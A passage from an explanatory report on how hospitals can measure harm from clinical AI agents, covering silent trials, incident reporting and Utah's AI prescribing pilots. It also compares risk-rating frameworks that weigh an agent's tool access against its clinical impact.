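Simulations can be repeated safely thousands of times at low cost, which makes them useful for finding rare failures. But they find only failures that the simulated patients can trigger, and these patients may not behave like real ones. Shawon and colleagues haven't yet compared their simulations with real conversations. Their simulated patients and the system they tested also ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so the two might share errors that a real patient would expose.

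People may also fail to spot the errors when they read the conversations. Shawon and colleagues deliberately changed 292 medical facts to similar ones, such as diabetes to prediabetes. Agreement between two human raters on whether the simulated patients had stated their medical facts correctly was 0.73 overall, but only 0.30 on the altered facts. An AI judge had the same difficulty. If trained raters can't agree on subtle substitutions with the correct history in front of them, a busy nurse is unlikely to notice one.

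Simulation also cannot show that a real patient was injured. A simulated patient's report of following bad advice is a language model's prediction of what a person would do. Researchers could use this prediction as a starting estimate for the adoption term, as long as they later replaced it with data from real people.

### Silent trials and chart review

In a silent trial, an agent runs on real patients' cases, but nobody treating those patients sees its output. An agent that places orders would record each order instead of sending it. Reviewers can then count the serious errors it makes under real conditions, with missing notes and unusual patients, without putting anyone at risk.

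The trial can't measure how many of the AI's errors clinicians would adopt, but it can show how often they make the same errors on their own. The hospital needs that rate to estimate net harm. Cusacovich and colleagues measured it by hiding their assistant's suggestions in some simulated consultations.

Reviewers in a silent trial can miss errors of omission if they only compare the agent's advice with what the clinician did. If neither considered a heart attack, the reviewers will record agreement. An agent that asks questions is also hard to test in a silent trial. The chest-pain adviser would have to work from the nurse's conversation, so the trial wouldn't test whether its own questions bring out the important symptoms.

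Measuring rare errors requires a very large trial. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Finding none in 1,000 cases is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per 1,000, or 30 serious errors over the 10,000 uses in the worked example.

Once clinicians can see the advice, researchers can review patients' charts to find out what happened next. In the AI Consult review in Kenya, for example, clinical officers followed at least some of the potentially harmful advice in 67 of 1,469 visits, and follow-up found no patients harmed by it.

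Finding no injuries after 67 adopted errors is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a lot of harm. Even if the follow-up could detect every injury, the result is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 4% per adopted error. That would be about 20 injuries over 10,000 similar visits, though the true number could also be zero. The error and adoption terms are much better established here than the harm term, and the same is probably true of most medical AI.

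Chart review also has limitations. A patient who gets worse may go to another hospital, and a patient who used a chatbot at home may have no chart that mentions it. Reviewers who know that a patient died may judge the advice more harshly. They also see only what somebody wrote down, so they may miss that the agent failed to ask about a symptom.

An agent that acts is easier to review than one that advises. The hospital's systems normally record each order or deleted appointment with a time and an account name. Advice may go unrecorded unless the hospital saves it, and even then the record may not show whether a nurse followed it or had already reached the same decision. Hospitals may therefore find it easiest to collect data on the agents that technical scores already rate as risky, and may know least about agents that advise.

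A randomised trial compares what happens to patients with and without the agent, so researchers don't have to estimate each term. It is the most direct measure of net harm, but it must be very large to detect rare injuries, and the later AI Consult trial was too small to do so.

### Reporting errors after release

Incident reports can catch rare failures that trials miss, because they can come from every hospital that uses an agent. In August 2026 the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving clinical AI. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that healthcare had no central system for tracking wrong AI outputs or how often they reach patients. The network covers AI tools as well as medical devices, which matters because many AI advisers may not legally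 count as devices.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. The 35% is perhaps the most useful figure for planning a reporting system, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

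People also don't report some errors they do recognise. *AI use in diagnostic care* (2026), ECRI's announcement of its annual list of patient safety concerns, includes both a failure to recognise and report harm and a "culture of blame". HIT Consultant (2026) reports ECRI's finding that this culture discourages healthcare workers from reporting safety concerns and near misses. A nurse who followed an agent's bad advice about chest pain might reasonably fear that a report would call the nurse's judgement into question as much as the agent's.

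Reports are probably even less likely to capture omissions. A doctor can see that an agent recommended the wrong drug, but might never connect a late cancer diagnosis with a test that the agent didn't mention months earlier.

Even complete reports wouldn't give a rate of harm without the number of uses. Ten injuries in 1,000 uses would be alarming, but ten in 10 million might compare well with ordinary care. A rise in reports could mean that an agent has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that staff have become more willing to report harm. Hospitals could partly solve this by recording each use of an agent and including the totals with their reports.

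ECRI plans to go beyond voluntary reports. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices once they are in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals buying such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

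## How should tool access and clinical impact be combined?

A hospital often has to decide how closely to check an agent before injury data are available. The best approach is to rate tool access and clinical impact separately, and to let a high rating on either one trigger its own controls. Merging the two ratings into one number can hide a serious clinical risk when tool access is narrow. Several frameworks from 2026 are meant to address this problem, but there is no evidence yet that their ratings predict harm to patients.

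### The case for tool access

An agent that can place orders takes away the doctor's chance to notice a wrong dose before the drug is ordered. It can also act faster than people can review its work, so it could apply a faulty dosing rule to a whole ward overnight. An agent that only gives advice would repeat the same error, but each doctor can reject the advice, and one complaint may be enough to warn the others.

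*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order without approval. It recommends human review before any action that is irreversible or has serious consequences.

The interviews in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* suggest that developers and hospitals already work this way. Between August and December 2025, the researchers spoke to 20 people in the US who build, study or use medical AI. Nearly all said that current systems need ongoing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". For example, one assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators cuts the time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but a clinician still reviews the changes before they take effect.

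One participant argued that the acceptable error rate depends on whether somebody can correct a mistake later. A moderate rate might be tolerable in primary care, where patients come back, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. The study also recommends giving more weight to errors that stay in the record for a long time. Tool access is therefore worth considering, because an agent that can write in the chart can leave such errors there.

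### Utah's acne pilot

Another participant doubted that people would ever want agents to diagnose a patient and then prescribe a drug. About a year later, Utah authorised a pilot in which AI does something close to this for acne. The company Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that its app would issue first prescriptions to adults in the state. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

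According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app in the pilot offers only topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. It chooses from preapproved treatment pathways and can't write open-ended prescriptions. These limits on its tool access reduce the damage a wrong prescription could do.

The pilot also has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes as follows:

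| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if the AI agrees with physicians 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

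ASCO AI in Oncology specifies daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. If 500 patients joined evenly over the second stage's minimum of eight weeks, about 60 would get prescriptions between weekly reviews, compared with about 9 between daily ones. A faulty rule could affect every patient in that interval before a physician saw the first case.

The safety target is also weaker than it sounds. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The real rate for acne creams is probably much lower, but the main reason to think so is the short list of treatments. That list can't prevent every harm. The AI could mistake another skin condition for acne, and the patient might then put off seeing a doctor. An app that only gave advice could cause the same delay.

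Utah has set stricter targets for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Legion's AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Both systems can issue prescriptions, so tool access alone doesn't explain the stricter targets, but the seriousness of Legion's patients' conditions might.

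Utah's medical board worried that a third system, Doctronic, would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase.

It is also unclear how federal law applies to the acne pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

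### A scale based on who authorises each action

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of clinical autonomy. Here they are with an illustration of each:

| Level | Name | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays a chest-pain guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The chest-pain adviser recommends how urgently a caller needs care |
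| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | An agent prepares a drug order for a doctor to sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Nolla's AI issues prescriptions in the pilot's second stage |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | An agent adjusts a patient's insulin for months and revises its own plan |

A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so the same product can have several. Nolla's AI would move from A2 to A3 when physicians stopped approving prescriptions in advance, even if the software stayed the same.

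Two boundaries on the scale matter most. At the "action-enablement boundary", between A1 and A2, the AI starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case. At the "delegation boundary", between A2 and A3, the AI starts to act without that authorisation.

Clinicians seem to find this kind of distinction natural. Mache and colleagues interviewed physicians and nurses, who distinguished between consulting an AI tool and delegating part of their work to it, although the briefing hadn't introduced the idea. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical step.

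The scale is much less helpful for comparing advisers. Liu and Liu describe an AI's influence on decisions, but they base its level on its authority to act and on whether a person authorises each case. The chest-pain adviser would therefore be at A1, the same level as an agent that recommends a moisturiser. Their framework partly makes up for this with an "autonomy safety case", which sets out the evidence for giving an AI its authority in a particular setting and the risks that remain. They also propose recording the AI's permissions and operating conditions, and reducing or suspending its authority if those conditions are no longer met.

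Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. That is sensible, but a hospital shouldn't assume an agent is safe just because it stays at A1.

### VITAL's multipliers and minimum ratings

*VITAL* starts with an agent's base risk and multiplies it by three other factors:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

*A* is the base risk, scored from 1 to 10, and is unrelated to the A0–A4 levels. An agent that retrieves or summarises information scores 1 or 2, one that makes recommendations scores 5 or 6, and one that carries out preapproved actions scores 7. Agents that pursue goals, balance competing objectives or change their own behaviour score highest.

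The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo and outputs that are hard to explain. The patient multiplier is 1 if there is no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 for an indirect effect, 1.5 if the output affects who can join a trial, and 3 for direct patient care or safety-critical actions.

A score below 5 is Low, and the Moderate, High and Very High categories start at 5, 10 and 20. Scores above 35 are Critical. *VITAL* applies the formula to four uses in drug development:

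| What the agent does | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks possible trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate |
| Studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10 | High |
| Recommends ways to speed up slow enrolment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High |
| Compares trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very High |

None of these agents carries out its own recommendations. The agent that compares designs still scores 30.4, because a poor design is hard to undo and could affect many participants. The agent that studies diseases has read-only access to its source data, but its base risk of 8 is higher than that of an agent that sends messages to trial sites automatically. So a combined score doesn't have to be low just because an agent has few permissions.

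The formula alone can still underrate clinical risk. An agent that summarises patients' charts for their doctors has a base risk of 2. If its output is transparent and easy to correct, it scores 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 6, which is only Moderate, even though a summary that leaves out a blood thinner could kill a patient.

*VITAL* therefore has a "patient floor rule" that overrides low scores. Any agent involved in direct patient care is rated at least Very High, and Critical if its base risk is 7 or more. The chart summariser would move up two categories. The chest-pain adviser would score 5 × 3 = 15 with the other multipliers at 1, and the rule would raise it from High to Very High. An agent that placed drug orders without approval would be Critical. These ratings are sensible, but the summariser's and the adviser's come from the floor rule, not the multiplication.

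The paper describes the multipliers as illustrative. In its tests, a narrower range of multipliers moved three of the four drug development uses down one category, but the agent that compares trial designs still scored highest and the one that ranks sites still scored lowest. A company could therefore trust the formula to identify its highest- and lowest-scoring uses, but small choices about the numbers could decide how much checking the others get.

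### Two axes for clinical trial sites

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) rates autonomy and impact on the trial separately. Autonomy has four levels, from administrative support to acting without review. Impact ranges from low, for work such as scheduling, to critical, for decisions such as whether to exclude a participant.

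Consent material shows why both axes are useful. An AI that drafts an explanation of a trial for participants and one that writes internal summaries both have the lowest level of autonomy. But a misleading explanation could persuade someone to join a trial they would otherwise have refused, so the first AI's impact is high. Wójcik and colleagues recommend limiting the explanation to approved material, getting ethical and legal review, telling participants that they are dealing with AI, and giving them a way to reach staff. An internal summary needs only light human review.

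They list requirements for each axis and make recommendations for seven common uses, but they don't provide a rule for every combination of autonomy and impact. A trial site would have to decide for itself how to treat, say, a scheduling agent that acts without review.

Their plan for introducing AI includes a pilot in which people check every high-impact output, such as a judgement about who is eligible. For moderate-impact work, they can check a sample, as long as they also review everything the system flags. The AI runs alongside the existing process. The site agrees in advance what results would be good enough and what would make it withdraw the tool.

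### Records attached to each skill

Xu and colleagues argue that anyone governing healthcare skills should treat clinical impact as separate from technical permission risk and assess it alongside autonomy and tool access. They would also label each skill with its review status, origin, change history and intended use.

The record for a clinic's chest-pain skill might show that an emergency physician approved version 3 in May, that its rules come from a particular guideline, and that it is only for nurses taking calls from adults. If somebody then changed the threshold for calling an ambulance, version 4 would appear as unreviewed. Another clinic that wanted to put the skill in a patient app could see that nobody had approved it for that purpose.

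This would be more useful than a general disclaimer because it would give a hospital something to check. But the record wouldn't stop an agent from loading an unreviewed version unless the agent's software enforced it. The existing field for listing a skill's permissions has the same weakness.

### Multiplying, averaging or keeping both ratings

Suppose a hospital rates three agents from 1 to 5 for tool access and clinical impact, and tries three ways of combining the ratings:

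| Agent | Tool access | Clinical impact | Product | Average | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-pain adviser | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Scheduling agent | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Order-placing agent | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 5 |

Multiplying the ratings for tool access and clinical impact ranks the scheduling agent above the chest-pain adviser, because the adviser's low tool access rating offsets its high clinical rating. If the scale for tool access started at 0, the adviser's combined score would be 0, however deadly its mistakes were.

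Multiplying factors makes sense when harm requires all of them, as with the probability that an agent makes an error and the probability that somebody acts on it. But harm doesn't require tool access, because an agent's advice alone can injure a patient. Another problem, which *VITAL* acknowledges, is that the factors may interact. For example, an unclear explanation may matter more when the resulting action is hard to reverse.

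Averaging isn't much better, because it gives the adviser and the scheduling agent the same score, as if having few permissions made up for dangerous advice.

Taking the higher rating, as the ARC framework does in practice, puts the adviser above the scheduling agent. This works well for deciding whether an agent needs a close look, since a low rating for one kind of risk can't offset a high rating for the other. However, it gives the adviser the same score as the order-placing agent, which has both kinds of risk. The more properties assessors add, the more agents end up in the top group.

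Keeping both ratings avoids these problems and helps the hospital choose controls for each agent. The hospital should test the adviser's answers, including for omissions, and measure how often nurses act on its mistakes. For the scheduling agent, it should limit deletions, log every change and make sure staff can restore lost appointments. The order-placing agent needs both sets of controls, plus either a doctor's approval for each order or a short list of permitted drugs like the one in Utah.

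Other specialists have also moved away from a single scale. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends using clinical risk and the potential effect on patients to decide which actions an agent may take by itself. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers medical robots, recommends reporting four dimensions of autonomy because a single label can hide important differences.

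A hospital that can review only one agent at a time needs a single ranking, which two ratings don't provide. It could sort agents by the higher of their two ratings and use the lower one to break ties. The order-placing agent would then come first, followed by the adviser and the scheduling agent.

### Are clinical ratings too subjective?

Raters will sometimes disagree about clinical impact, but security scanners also disagree about technical risk.

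An advantage of the A0–A4 scale is that it is easier to establish whether a person approves each action, because an inspector can watch the workflow. But Liu and Liu require the approval to be informed, and an inspector would have to judge whether a doctor who signs 50 orders in ten minutes meets that standard. Yang and colleagues point out that existing frameworks don't define how much review is enough to be meaningful.

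Hospitals could reduce disagreement by asking raters more concrete questions, such as whether a wrong answer could lead to death or lasting injury, whether the patient would act on it before a clinician saw it, and how soon somebody would notice the mistake. If the raters still disagreed, the hospital could use the higher rating until it had better evidence.

### Would too many skills need review?

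More than half of the 557 healthcare skills that Xu and colleagues studied influence or drive health decisions, so a strict rule could create a lot of work. Their published counts of clinical impact by autonomy level make it possible to compare several rules. High autonomy here means L4 or L5 on their scale:

| Skills that get a full review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influences or drives decisions, or has high autonomy | 343 | 62% |
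| Drives decisions, or has high autonomy | 151 | 27% |
| Influences or drives decisions, and has high autonomy | 72 | 13% |
| Drives decisions, and has high autonomy | 13 | 2% |

The third rule, which requires both properties, keeps the workload low but would skip 235 of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions.

The second rule is a reasonable compromise. It covers every skill that drives decisions and every skill with high autonomy, but leaves out 192 skills that influence decisions and have less autonomy. Clinicians could check a sample of those, much as Wójcik and colleagues suggest for moderate-impact work.

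The workload is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. A clinician who took half an hour to read each skill would need about 76 hours for 151 skills. A hospital would only have to review the skills it planned to use. Testing an agent on real cases would take far longer, so hospitals should reserve those tests for the agents with the highest ratings.

### What if an agent's use changes?

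A rating can go out of date when people start using an agent for something new. Utah's acne pilot with the company Nolla addresses this by contract. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can offer only the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The agreement lasts 12 months. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, which gives the company a reason to watch for new problems.

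Most hospitals won't have a contract like this for every agent, but they can decide which changes require a new rating. *VITAL* calls for checking an agent again after important changes to its model, prompts, tools, permissions or intended use. For example, the agent that studies diseases would need a new rating if it gained the ability to change records.

None of this helps with tools that a hospital doesn't know about. Wójcik and colleagues describe a trial coordinator who pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot, gets a plausible summary and doesn't notice that it omits a reason to exclude the patient. The site has no rating for that chatbot and can't tell afterwards which model produced the summary. They warn that rules for approved AI may cover the smaller part of the problem, and recommend giving staff an approved tool for the same work. An approval process that is too slow could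 therefore leave a hospital with less control over clinical risk.

### What validation is missing?

It is not yet clear whether different people would give the same agent the same rating under these frameworks. Wójcik and colleagues describe theirs as unvalidated and did not test it with trial staff, sponsors or regulators. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether raters agree, how much work their scale creates and how it affects care.

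*VITAL* has the most detailed plan, which is to test the framework for 12 to 18 months on three to five AI systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA and measure how often independent assessors choose the same risk category. It also suggests changing some of the systems without telling assessors whether each change should affect the risk. A good framework would raise the rating when an agent gained a dangerous permission and leave it unchanged after a trivial update. However, people at both companies helped to develop *VITAL*, so assessors there may agree with each other more often than outsiders would.

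Agreement among assessors wouldn't prove that their ratings are right, because they could all make the same mistake. The planned study of *VITAL* also doesn't include a count of patient injuries, and five systems would be too few to show whether higher ratings go with more harm. Researchers would need to rate many agents before release and then compare the agents' rates of serious errors, adopted errors and injuries.

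Such a study would have to account for how the ratings affect supervision. If a hospital most closely supervises the agents it rates riskiest, the supervision may prevent most of the injuries those agents would cause, and the ratings will look wrong. Researchers should therefore rate each agent before adding controls, as *VITAL* does, and count the errors that the controls catch as well as those that reach patients.

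Utah's pilots could supply some of this evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to report monthly on renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients' health. But these reports cover AI that can prescribe. To find out whether tool access or clinical impact is the better guide to harm, researchers would need equally detailed reports on agents that only give advice.
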